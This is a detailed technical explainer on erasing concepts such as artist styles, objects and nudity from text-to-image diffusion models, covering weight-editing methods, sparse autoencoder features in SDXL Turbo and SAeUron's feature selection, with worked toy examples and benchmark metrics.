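# Removing concepts from text-to-image diffusion models with sparse autoencoder features

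## Removing concepts from image generators, and what a sparse autoencoder is

Concept erasure, which many papers call unlearning, means stopping a text-to-image model from generating one concept, such as a painter's style, a kind of object or nudity, while it can still generate everything else. It is needed because developers train image generators on huge, loosely filtered collections of pictures from the internet, and the finished models can imitate living artists and produce pornography. Until 2025, researchers mostly erased concepts by altering the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Since January 2025, a growing number of papers have instead altered the activations, the numbers the network computes while generating a particular image. These methods use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few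 directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of those directions match something a person can name, such as a dog's ears or a cartoon look, and suppressing the directions that match a concept during generation can keep it out of the picture.

### How the image generator works

Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion, an open model based on the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An image autoencoder (not a sparse one) compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, and its decoder turns the grid back into a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. The denoiser uses these vectors as a guide while it turns noise into an image step by step. It is a U-Net in Stable Diffusion and a transformer in some newer models.

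To train the denoiser, developers take the compressed version of a captioned picture, add random noise $\epsilon$ of a strength that depends on the timestep $t$, and adjust the weights $\theta$ until the network predicts that noise well from the noisy grid $z_t$, the timestep and the caption's vectors $c$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Generation reverses this process. The sampler starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise that the denoiser predicts, feeds the slightly cleaner grid back in, and repeats. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses 50 steps to collect training data and 100 to test its eraser, while SDXL Turbo, a faster relative of Stable Diffusion, needs one to four. Earlier research, summarised in *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), found that the layout forms in the early steps, followed by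 the content, and then the material and style.

The prompt enters the denoiser through cross-attention. Every position in the image grid has its own activation vector, and a cross-attention layer lets that position read from the prompt's vectors. Learned matrices turn the image's activations into queries $Q$ and the prompt's vectors into keys $K$ and values $V$, and the layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

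The softmax gives each image position a set of weights over the pieces of the prompt, and the position receives the weighted average of the pieces' values. Where a dog is taking shape, the word "dog" can get most of the weight. The U-Net has cross-attention blocks both on the path down to a coarse grid and on the path back up. Researchers name these blocks by location; for example, up.1.1 is on the upward path. In Cywiński and Deja's experiments, one such block outputs a 16-by-16 grid of positions with a vector of 1,280 numbers at each, and the SAE decomposes these vectors.

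One more piece of machinery matters later. To make images follow the prompt more closely, Stable Diffusion uses classifier-free guidance, a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replace the prompt with an empty token $\varnothing$ at random, so that one network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without. At each generation step the denoiser then runs twice. The conditional pass reads the prompt, the unconditional pass reads the empty token, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions by a factor $s$ greater than 1:

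$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

Anyone changing activations inside the denoiser therefore has to choose which pass to change them in. If both predictions shift by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, so guidance does not amplify the shift. Surkov and colleagues had this problem with SDXL, the slower model that SDXL Turbo is based on, where adding a feature in both passes weakened its effect. They instead add the feature in the conditional pass and subtract it in the unconditional one.

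### Erasers that change the weights

The easiest safeguards to add sit outside the denoiser. The first Stable Diffusion release came with a filter that censors explicit images after generation, but anyone with the public code can disable it. For version 2.0, the developers filtered the training data and trained again, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 risky prompts through both versions. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still produced 417. They argued for removing the concept from the finished model's weights, which is faster than retraining and which a user cannot undo by deleting a line of code.

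Their method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), turns guidance against the concept. It fine-tunes a copy of the denoiser, with weights $\theta$, so that its prediction for the concept's name $c$ matches what the frozen original, with weights $\theta^*$, would predict if guidance of strength $\eta$ pushed away from $c$:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big]$$

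The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, which suits removing an artist's style when the prompt names the artist. ESD-u changes the other weights and suits removing nudity, which often appears in images whose prompts never mention it.

Concept ablation (CA), also from 2023, fine-tunes the model towards an anchor concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it as aligning the erased concept with a broader category, so that a prompt for a particular painter would produce a generic painting.

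Unified Concept Editing (UCE, 2024) does without training by gradient steps. It replaces only the cross-attention matrices that produce keys and values. The new matrix $W$ should send the text vector $c_i$ of each unwanted concept to where the old matrix $W^o$ sent a harmless substitute $c_i^*$, and should disturb a list of protected concepts $c_j$ as little as possible. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, write the objective as

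$$\min_W \sum_{i}\|Wc_i - W^o c_i^*\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_{j}\|Wc_j - W^o c_j\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\|W - W^o\|_F^2$$

The last term keeps $W$ close to the original overall and guarantees a closed-form solution, so the edit is a single matrix calculation.

SalUn (2024) returns to fine-tuning but changes only the weights that a gradient-based saliency map marks as important for the concept. MACE ("mass concept erasure"), from the same year, aims to remove many concepts from one model.

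Cywiński and Deja make two complaints about the fine-tuned erasers, and later SAE work set out to address both. First, it is unclear what the edit changed, because fine-tuning moves a great many weights by small amounts and nobody can identify the erased concept from those changes. UCE is not much better, since its minimum-norm solution, as Novello and Tonello point out, tends to spread tiny updates across the whole matrix. Second, an attacker can bring the concept back with an adversarial prompt, which is optimised until the erased concept reappears. Such prompts work on many edited models that no longer generate the concept from the plain word. Cywiński and Deja conclude that the fine-tuned models often mask a concept without removing it.

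I think they overreach in presenting the second problem as a consequence of the first. An edit can be both opaque and thorough, and in their own tests a few fine-tuned erasers withstand attacks.

The SAE is an add-on that runs during generation, so anyone who has the model files can detach it. Cywiński and Deja concede this drawback, and Novello and Tonello raise it as an objection. The method suits models that users can reach only through a service.

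### From neurons to features

A concept inside the denoiser usually can't be isolated in a single neuron, meaning one coordinate of the activation vector, because one neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call this polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that a network has far more concepts to represent than it has coordinates, so it spreads each concept over many coordinates, and different concepts share coordinates.

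An SAE looks for the overlapping directions. Take the activation vector $x$ at one image position, with $d$ coordinates. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $z$ of $n$ numbers, almost all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list. In the form that Cywiński and Deja use:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

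Training determines the matrices $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ and the offset $b_{pre}$. Each of the $n$ dictionary entries is a feature. Feature $i$ has activation $z_i$, and its feature direction is the $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$. The decoder multiplies this direction by $z_i$ and adds the result to the sum. Papers also call features "latents" or "neurons", but "latent" can also mean the compressed image, and "neuron" can also mean a coordinate of $x$.

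As a toy example, let $x = (4.1,\ 2.0,\ 3.9,\ 2.0)$, with a dictionary of eight features and an offset of zero. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each feature direction, and TopK keeps the two largest results. The names "dog" and "cartoon" are invented for this example.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder result | Activation after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("dog") | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
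| 2 ("cartoon") | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 to 8 | the negatives of 1 to 4 | −6.0, −2.0, −0.1, −0.1 | 0 |

The decoder adds 6 times the first direction to 2 times the second and gets $(4, 2, 4, 2)$. The reconstruction error, the part that the two features miss, is $(0.1,\ 0,\ -0.1,\ 0)$, and its squared length is 0.02.

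The second neuron of this vector has a value of 2.0, which is 3 from the dog minus 1 from the cartoon style. A weaker dog in a photograph, with an activation of 4 and no cartoon feature, would give the same value. We can't distinguish the two cases from that neuron alone, but we can from their feature lists. We ablate the cartoon feature by setting its activation to zero, decoding, and adding the reconstruction error back. The vector becomes $(3.1,\ 3.0,\ 2.9,\ 3.0)$, which keeps the dog's contribution of 3 at each coordinate.

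It survives so cleanly because the first four directions are at right angles to each other. A real dictionary has many more directions than the space has dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles, and subtracting one feature also shifts the vector along nearby directions. Experiments are needed to measure how much this harms other concepts.

Training needs no labels. It only has to make the reconstruction good, with a loss of

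$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

Sparsity makes the decomposition informative. With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum, and limiting the number of active features pushes the SAE towards directions it can reuse across many images. Earlier SAEs enforced sparsity with a penalty on the activations. TopK instead keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each vector and sets the rest to zero.

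Cywiński and Deja train with BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ vectors, so the number kept can vary from vector to vector. With $k = 32$ and 256 positions per image, an image has 8,192 active features on average, but single images in their data range from 5,103 to 11,276. Detailed patches have more active features than plain backgrounds. After training, each vector again keeps a fixed number of activations, $k$.

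The expansion factor is the ratio $n/d$. Cywiński and Deja use 16, which gives 20,480 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers. Large dictionaries tend to accumulate dead features, which never become active. Cywiński and Deja count a feature as dead after 10 million training samples without an activation. To reduce the number of dead features, the term $L_{aux}$ adds a second reconstruction error computed from them alone, so that training keeps adjusting features that would otherwise get no signal. Its weight $\alpha$ is 1/32.

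Real reconstructions are much less accurate than the toy one. The two SAEs that Cywiński and Deja train for objects and for styles leave 18.1% and 19.8% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Allowing more active features reduces the error. On one block of SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues explain 57.2% of the variance with $k = 5$, 64.2% with $k = 10$ and 70.6% with $k = 20$, all with 5,120 features. With only 640 features at $k = 10$, they explain 52.5%. Both groups keep the unexplained part of the activations when they make an edit. Cywiński and Deja add the error back afterward, and Surkov and colleagues add or subtract feature directions on the original activations. This protects image quality, but any trace of a concept in the unexplained part also reaches the rest of the denoiser unchanged.

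The loss has no term for dogs or styles, so training doesn't guarantee that features will match concepts people care about. That they often do is an empirical finding, and the early evidence came from language models. In 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy used SAE features to remove a subset of biological knowledge from language models, which Cywiński and Deja name as the work closest to their own.

### How papers score an erasure

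A concept eraser has to remove its target and spare everything else, but early work largely did not measure this selectivity. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built the *UnlearnCanvas* benchmark to measure it. They took 20 photographs for each of 20 kinds of object and used a commercial service to render every photograph in 60 artistic styles, so each image has both an object label and a style label. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images and trained classifiers to recognise the objects and styles. The artificial styles are deliberately easy to tell apart. A classifier identifies the style of generated images correctly 98% of the time, compared with 56.7% in a comparable test with real paintings from the WikiArt collection. Cywiński and Deja test on 50 of the styles.

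Three scores come out of it. Suppose the target is the Van Gogh style.

- **Unlearning accuracy (UA)** is the share of images from Van Gogh prompts that the classifier does not recognise as Van Gogh.
- **In-domain retain accuracy (IRA)** is the share of images in other styles that it still recognises correctly.
- **Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA)** is the share of images whose object it still recognises. When the target is an object, the roles of style and object swap.

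Higher is better for all three scores, but UA also counts a ruined image as a success, because the classifier fails to recognise the target in it. Their average can also mislead, because an eraser that did nothing would score near zero on UA and near 100% on the other two, and so would still average about two thirds. The retention scores cover only the benchmark's own objects and styles, so they don't measure damage to anything else.

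Two broader measures partly fill that gap. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) passes generated and reference images through a pretrained image network and compares the mean and spread of the resulting vectors; lower is better. It describes a whole batch, so a few bad images barely change it. CLIPScore uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to measure how well an image fits its prompt. Higher is better for ordinary prompts, and lower is better when the prompt names the erased concept. CLIPScores fall in a narrow range in practice. In Cywiński and Deja's test on everyday captions, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 31.34 and the lowest-scoring erasure method scores 28.14.

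The standard test for nudity is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), the same 4,703 prompts that Gandikota and colleagues used. Researchers generate an image for each prompt and run NudeNet, a body-part detector, on the results. Counts from different papers are not directly comparable. Gandikota and colleagues report 796 images with exposed parts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Cywiński and Deja report 743 for the same model, but their figure is the sum of detections over eight categories, with a confidence threshold of 0.6. Armpits, bellies and feet make up 381 of the 743, so a lower total need not mean much less explicit imagery. Zhang and colleagues add that I2P has no ground truth for the boundary between safe and unsafe.

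Attack success rate measures how often an erased concept comes back. The usual test for nudity starts with 143 prompts that make the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nudity. The rate before attack is the percentage that still do so after erasure. An attack program called UnlearnDiffAtk then optimises each prompt against the erased model, and the rate after attack is the percentage that succeed. Lower is better, and a wide gap between the two rates suggests that the eraser hid the concept only from ordinary prompts. On UnlearnCanvas, researchers instead report how much UA drops under attack, which can overstate how often erased objects return. The classifier must pick one of its 20 classes even when the object has vanished and nothing has replaced it. Its guess is then close to random, so with repeated attempts it eventually labels an image as the erased object when the object isn't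 there.

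## October 2024: interpretable features inside SDXL Turbo

In an October 2024 study, Surkov and colleagues trained some of the first SAEs for a text-to-image denoiser. They wanted to learn what the blocks inside SDXL Turbo compute and whether changing one feature would change the picture predictably, which it often did. They weren't trying to erase anything, but later erasure methods use the same basic edit, which adds or subtracts a feature direction. For the NeurIPS 2025 version, they added a benchmark of image edits. The clearest failure on it came when they tried to delete an object.

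### A model that finishes in one step

SDXL normally takes 20 to 50 steps to make a picture. SDXL Turbo is a distilled version trained to get a similar result in far fewer steps, and Surkov and colleagues ran it with one. Each block then computes a single grid of activations per picture. In a slower model, the same block runs dozens of times on steadily cleaner input, and an SAE has to work on the activations from every step. With only one step, no later step can undo an edit. SDXL Turbo also runs without classifier-free guidance, which removes another complication.

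The U-Net has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention. To choose among them, the group switched off one block at a time, generated images for five prompts and compared the results by eye. Four blocks near the middle of the network made the most difference: down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1.

Each block reads a grid of vectors and adds something to it. If $D^{in}_{ij}$ is the vector at grid position $(i,j)$ on entry and $c$ stands for the prompt's vectors, the block computes

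$$D^{out}_{ij} = D^{in}_{ij} + \Delta D_{ij}, \qquad \Delta D_{ij} = \mathrm{Transformer}(D^{in}, c)_{ij}$$

The group trained their SAEs on the update $\Delta D$ rather than the output $D^{out}$, which still contains everything that earlier layers wrote into the grid. An SAE trained on the output would have to describe all of that as well, and nobody could tell whether a given feature came from this block or an earlier one. Lei and Yao (2026) make the same choice for SDXL in *SharedSAE*, reasoning that updates show a block's own contribution more directly.

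Surkov and colleagues generated training images from 1.5 million captions in LAION-COCO, a set of machine-written captions for web pictures. Each block produces a 16-by-16 grid of 1,280-number vectors per image, which gave 384 million vectors per block. They trained a separate SAE for each block and used it at all 256 positions. The main dictionaries have 5,120 features, with $k$ up to 160, and no features were dead at the end of training. Most of the published example images come from an early set of SAEs with $k = 10$.

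They also measured how much the image changes when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a block's real update, using LPIPS, a learned score for how different two images look (0 for identical images). The share of variance an SAE explains is a poor guide to this change. At $k = 10$, the SAE for down.2.1 explains 73.7% of the variance, the most of the four, but its reconstruction also changes the image most, with an LPIPS of 0.258. The SAE for up.0.1 explains 67.1% and has an LPIPS of 0.145.

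Surkov and colleagues' figures at $k = 10$ average 34% unexplained variance across the four blocks. Lei and Yao got a higher share, 49.2%, when they tested one-step SAEs of this kind on 500 prompts of their own. Different prompts and a different way of scaling the activations may explain some of the gap.

### Adding and subtracting a feature

To make feature $\rho$ stronger or weaker, the group changes the update at each position:

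$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\, S^{\rho}_{ij}\, \mathbf{f}_\rho$$

Here $S^{\rho}_{ij}$ is the feature's activation at that position, $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ is its direction, and $\beta$ is a number the experimenter picks. The edit multiplies the feature's contribution by $1+\beta$. Setting $\beta = -1$ ablates the feature, and a lower $\beta$ makes the multiplier negative.

In the earlier toy vector $(4.1,\ 2.0,\ 3.9,\ 2.0)$, the "cartoon" feature has an activation of 2 and the direction $(0.5,\ -0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5)$. With $\beta = -1$, the result is $(3.1,\ 3.0,\ 2.9,\ 3.0)$, the same as before. With $\beta = -6$, it is $(-1.9,\ 8.0,\ -2.1,\ 8.0)$. The cartoon part then points the other way at five times its original strength, and the vector is very different from the one the block produced. Surkov and colleagues use $\beta = -6$ in many of their demonstrations and describe it as turning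 a feature off, although it pushes the feature far past zero.

The size of the edit scales with the feature's activation, so nothing changes where the feature is inactive. This helps selectivity, because editing a sloth feature leaves a picture without a sloth unchanged. However, the edit also can't remove a sloth that doesn't activate the feature.

The experimenter can also replace $S^{\rho}$ with their own map. The group built an app in which a user paints over part of a picture and switches a feature on there, for example to put tiger stripes on a pirate's face. In another test, they ran the model on an empty prompt, discarded the block's normal update and inserted one feature at a typical strength to see what image that feature produces by itself.

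The guidance formula shows how much the group gain in SDXL by giving the edit opposite signs in the two passes. Suppose that the feature shifts the noise prediction by $\delta$ in whichever pass the experimenter adds it, and that the effect is roughly linear. The shifts in the final prediction are then:

| Edit | Shift in the guided prediction | With $s = 7.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add in both passes | $\delta$ | $1\,\delta$ |
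| Add in the conditional pass only | $s\,\delta$ | $7.5\,\delta$ |
| Add in the conditional pass, subtract in the unconditional | $(2s-1)\,\delta$ | $14\,\delta$ |

The images match this estimate. When Surkov and colleagues added the tiger-stripe feature in both passes, no stripes appeared, even at twice the strength they used for the other two options. Adding it only in the conditional pass produced stripes, and adding it there while subtracting it in the unconditional pass worked best. Suppressing a concept reverses these signs, so its feature is subtracted in the conditional pass and added in the unconditional one.

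### What the features match, and what each block does

One test prompt asks for a cinematic shot of a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. In down.2.1, the most active features include one for the sloth, one for the tuxedo, one for strings of lights and one for umbrellas and tents. At $\beta = -6$ the lights and umbrellas disappear, but suppressing the tuxedo feature gives the sloth another kind of suit. This erases the tuxedo, although someone who wanted no formal wear in the picture would consider it a failure.

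Some features represented something other than what their position in the image suggested. One was active on the suit, but the images that activated it most strongly showed costumed characters at festive events.

To check that such examples were typical, the group took ten of the images that activate each feature most and used CLIP to measure how similar they are to each other. They ran the same test on single neurons. Two random images score 0.57 on average, and two images made from the same prompt score 0.89.

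| Block | Apparent role | Similarity, SAE features | Similarity, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition: which things are in the scene, their size and framing | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | Unclear; some features mark positions, such as the border of the image | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | Local details, such as buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, light, texture and style | 0.73 | 0.66 |

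Features outperform neurons in all four blocks, though only slightly in mid.0, where edits also have little visible effect. Hobbyists already knew down.2.1 and up.0.1 as the "composition" and "style" blocks, and the features refine that distinction. In up.0.1, turning a feature up or down often has opposite effects. For example, one feature shifts the colour between blue and orange, and another shifts a patch between shadow and light.

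The blocks also differ in how far an edit spreads. At $\beta = -10$, editing an up.0.1 feature changes pixels by an average of 125 where the feature is active and 27 where it is not, out of a maximum of 765. (The paper's table swaps the labels for the two areas, contradicting its text.) For down.2.1, the changes are 148 and 116. Suppressing a composition feature changes most of the image, so it may remove the right object but also alter everything around it.

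The down.2.1 features have strong enough effects to be labelled automatically. The group showed sample images to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and it wrote captions such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". They then generated images from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each caption. The feature was active somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% for random prompts. It covered more than 30% of the area in only 27% of the images from matching prompts.

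The feature never appears in the other 40% of matching images, so suppressing it would not affect them. Surkov and colleagues suggest that some captions are imprecise and that SDXL Turbo sometimes ignores the prompt, so the true share of misses is probably lower. The misses are still a good reason for an eraser to use several features per concept. The group did not score their SAEs as erasers, and no such score appeared until 2026.

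### Moving features from one picture to another

Surkov and colleagues adapted their benchmark, RIEBench (Representation-based Image Editing Benchmark), from PIEBench, an existing collection of image edits. Each test case has an original prompt and an edit prompt, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig" in place of "bunny". The nine kinds of edit are replacing an object, changing its content, pose, colour or material, changing the background or the style, and adding or deleting an object.

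1. The model runs on both prompts while the researchers record the SAE features in each run.
2. A segmentation program, Grounded SAM2, marks the relevant region in both pictures, here the bunny and the pig.
3. The researchers average each feature over its region. They rank all features from the four blocks by how much larger a share of the total activation they have in the pig than in the bunny, a score similar to the one Cywiński and Deja use.
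4. The model runs on the original prompt again. This time the researchers add the top-ranked features, those typical of the pig, and subtract the bottom-ranked ones, those typical of the bunny.
5. They repeat this with more or fewer features and at different strengths. For each result they compute the LPIPS distance from the original picture and the CLIP similarity to the edit prompt.

The group compared their features with two baselines. One moves individual neurons in the same way, and the other, a simple form of steering, transfers the blocks' whole updates without splitting them into features. The best method reaches the highest CLIP similarity for a given LPIPS distance, because it makes the requested change and leaves the rest of the image alone.

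SAE features did better than both baselines in eight of the nine categories. Surkov and colleagues also call the steering baseline "highly effective" and note that the SAE edit approaches it as more features are transferred. When all features are transferred, the two differ only by the reconstruction error. The SAE's advantage therefore comes from transferring only a few selected features. Concept erasure needs the same selectivity to remove a target without disturbing related concepts.

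The exception was deleting an object. The researchers compare the object with the rest of the picture, then subtract the features typical of the object inside its outline and add those typical of its surroundings. In one example, they try to remove the laptop from a picture of a lion in a suit sitting at a table. The laptop often disappeared from its original place and reappeared somewhere else, which they describe as a frequent failure.

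The likely cause is that the edit covers only one region while the prompt still contains the word "laptop". Cross-attention makes that word available to every other position, and the model draws the laptop at one of them. An eraser faces the same problem with every prompt that names its target. It has to suppress the concept wherever the concept's features become active, because it can't rely on an outline taken from an earlier picture.

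The scoring is also weaker for deletions than for other edits. An image that still contains a laptop matches "a lion in a suit sitting at a table" quite well, so a failed deletion barely lowers CLIP similarity to the edit prompt. Evaluating concept erasure requires a test for whether the target is present, such as the UnlearnCanvas classifiers or NudeNet.

The researchers also used RIEBench to study what each block does, by counting how often the ranking selected its features. For edits of colour, material, background and style, most of the selected features came from up.0.1, and for other edits most came from up.0.0. Few came from down.2.1, which surprised the researchers because they had seen strong effects there by eye. The choice of block thus depends on the concept, and Cywiński and Deja likewise choose different blocks for objects and styles.

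### From one step to many

Surkov and colleagues report that features trained on one-step SDXL Turbo also work, with no further training, when Turbo takes four steps and when the original SDXL takes 25. This matters for the erasers in later work, which run on models that take dozens of steps. An edit applied from the first step to the last changes the picture heavily, while one that starts later preserves more of the original. Features in up.0.1 take effect at later steps than those in down.2.1. Most of the evidence for these findings consists of example images.

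The method can be applied to Flux-schnell, but it needs new features because that model's denoiser is a transformer with different activations. The group picked layer 18, where edits had a large effect, and sampled a tenth of the image positions from a million one-step generations. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features and $k = 20$ on the resulting vectors of 3,072 numbers. Its features also work in four-step generation and in a related model, Flux-dev, at 25 steps. To get good results, they had to add the feature direction to the output of every layer from the 18th onward, a much broader edit than the one in SDXL Turbo.

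Other groups worked on slower models from the start. In *H-Space Sparse Autoencoders*, Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on h-space, the activations at the U-Net's narrowest point. They report that changing one feature at one step alters the finished image in a meaningful way, and present this as a route to safer image generators.

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) studied what features represent and did not edit images. They passed photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, averaged each layer's activations over all positions and trained SAEs on the averages. The layer with the clearest features depended on how fine the categories were. It was a layer on the upward path for cat and dog breeds, and the bottleneck for broad categories such as elephants and sailing ships. They measured clarity as the standard deviation of the class labels among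 a feature's top ten images, an odd choice because the result depends partly on how the dataset numbers its classes. A separate classifier supports the finding for breeds, as it identified 88.6% of the pets correctly from the upward layer and 70.0% from the bottleneck. Erasing one breed may therefore require a different layer from erasing all dogs.

The fullest account of timing is *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* by Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025). They object that a one-step model can't show how features develop during generation. They trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, at three blocks each. To label the features, they ran object detectors and a segmentation program on 40,000 generated images and named a feature after an object if the feature's active area overlapped the object well enough.

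With these labels, they could predict roughly where each object in the prompt would appear in the image, using only activations from the first step. At that step, the model's own prediction of the picture shows nothing recognisable. The overlap between predicted and actual areas was about 0.26, where 1 would be perfect. By the middle step, the layout was mostly final.

They then tried to force an object into one quarter of the picture by adding its features there and subtracting them everywhere else. Separately, they tried to change the style by adding a feature such as "cartoon" at every position.

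| Step at which they edit | Object ends up in the chosen quarter | Style edit counts as a success | LPIPS distance after the style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Last | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

An object would land in the right quarter 25% of the time by chance, so moving objects works only at the early step. The comparison isn't quite even, because the early edits used ten times the strength of the middle ones. The style figures look better than they are because Tinaz and colleagues count any rise in CLIP similarity to the target style as a success, and a small random change would pass that test about half the time. The average rise is more informative. It was 0.021 for the middle step and 0.007 or less for the other two. Early style edits mostly rearranged the picture without giving it the style.

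These edits add or move things, and the group did not test removal. If removal depends on timing in the same way, erasing an object would require suppressing it from the first steps, before the layout settles, while erasing a style could start in the middle steps and preserve the composition.

The early edits also needed very high strengths. Tinaz and colleagues attributed this to two routes around the block they edited. The U-Net's skip connections carry activations directly from the downward path to the upward path, and the unconditional pass ran without any edit. A suppressed concept could reach the image by the same routes.

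Surkov and colleagues find that in one-step SDXL Turbo, composition precedes style from one block to the next, and they compare this to slower models, which follow the same order from step to step. They also report that features are largely shared between steps, which would make a separate SAE for every step unnecessary. Cywiński and Deja trained a single SAE on activations from all steps, which takes less compute than training one for each step.

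## January 2025: how SAeUron selects and suppresses features in the denoiser

Cywiński and Deja released SAeUron in January 2025 and presented it that July at ICML, a machine learning conference. It removes concepts from ordinary Stable Diffusion by adapting the edit that Surkov and colleagues made by hand. A scoring rule picks the features that match a given concept. At every generation step, SAeUron multiplies those features by a negative number, which pushes the activations away from the concept. One SAE covers all the objects in the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, and another covers all the styles.

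### Choosing the block and training the SAE

Cywiński and Deja chose where to place each SAE by removing the cross-attention blocks one at a time, replacing each with the identity function, which passes its input on unchanged. Style vanished almost completely without up.1.2, so they put the style SAE there. The case for using up.1.1 for objects is weaker, because objects were still visible without it, though more degraded than when any other block was removed. This difference between the two blocks affects how strongly SAeUron has to suppress the selected features.

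The SAE receives the full output that the chosen block passes to the next one, whereas Surkov and colleagues used only the block's update. Using the full output helps with erasing a concept because the edit can also act on information about the concept that earlier layers added.

The training images come from the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that the UnlearnCanvas developers fine-tuned on the benchmark's objects and styles. Cywiński and Deja use 80 one-sentence prompts for each of the 20 objects and append a style name to cover the styles. None of these prompts appear in the benchmark's test. Cywiński and Deja save the block's activations at all 50 steps of each generation. Each step has 256 positions, so each image yields 12,800 training vectors. The SAE gets each vector separately, with no information about the position or step it came from.

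SAeUron saves activations only from the conditional pass, which uses the prompt. When it erases a concept, it runs the SAE on both the conditional and unconditional passes.

Both SAEs have 20,480 features with $k = 32$. On a single NVIDIA RTX A5000 graphics card, the object SAE took 28 hours to train and the style SAE took 59, partly because the style SAE made ten passes through its data instead of five. Only the object SAE had dead features after training. After every training step, Cywiński and Deja rescaled each feature direction to length 1, so a feature's activation equals the length of what it adds to the vector. They have published both SAEs, so anyone who wants to erase another object or style from the benchmark can skip the training.

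The SAE is trained without labels, but how well it erases a concept depends heavily on its training images. Cywiński and Deja trained a style SAE on 25 of the 50 styles and then tried to erase all 50. Unlearning accuracy was 99.8% for the styles in the training set and 51.0% for the others. Erasing a style outside the training set also did more harm to the remaining styles. The classifier still recognised 67.4% of them, compared with 99.2% when the erased style was in the training set.

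For nudity, SAeUron uses another SAE, trained on up.1.1 of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 30,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The training prompts also included "naked man" and "naked woman" to make sure that the SAE would learn relevant features. So whoever trains the SAE has to guess roughly what people will want to erase.

### Scoring the features

A trained SAE is a list of 20,480 unnamed directions, and the next job is to find the few that match, say, horses. Cywiński and Deja generate images from a validation set of prompts, 80 for each object or 20 for each style, and record every feature's activation at each of 100 steps. (The SAE saw only 50-step generations in training, but it copes with the finer schedule.) They then split the recorded activations into $\mathcal{D}_c$, from prompts with the concept $c$, and $\mathcal{D}_{\neg c}$, from prompts without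 it. If $\mu(i,t,\mathcal{D})$ is the average activation of feature $i$ at step $t$ over a set $\mathcal{D}$, the feature's share of all the activation at that step is

$$p_i(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{\mu(i,t,\mathcal{D})}{\delta + \sum_j \mu(j,t,\mathcal{D})}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The importance score is the difference between the feature's shares in the two sets:

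$$\mathrm{score}_i = p_i(\mathcal{D}_c) - p_i(\mathcal{D}_{\neg c})$$ A high score means that the feature takes up a much larger share in pictures of the concept than in other pictures.

In an invented example, the average activations of all features at one step add up to 20 on horse prompts and 20 on the other prompts.

| Feature | Average on horse prompts | Average on other prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
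| "horse's head" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.015 − 0.001 = 0.014 |
| "grass" | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.040 − 0.038 = 0.002 |
| "whiskers" | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.000 − 0.005 = −0.005 |

The grass feature is the most active of the three in horse pictures, but its score is only a seventh of the head feature's because pictures without horses contain nearly as much grass.

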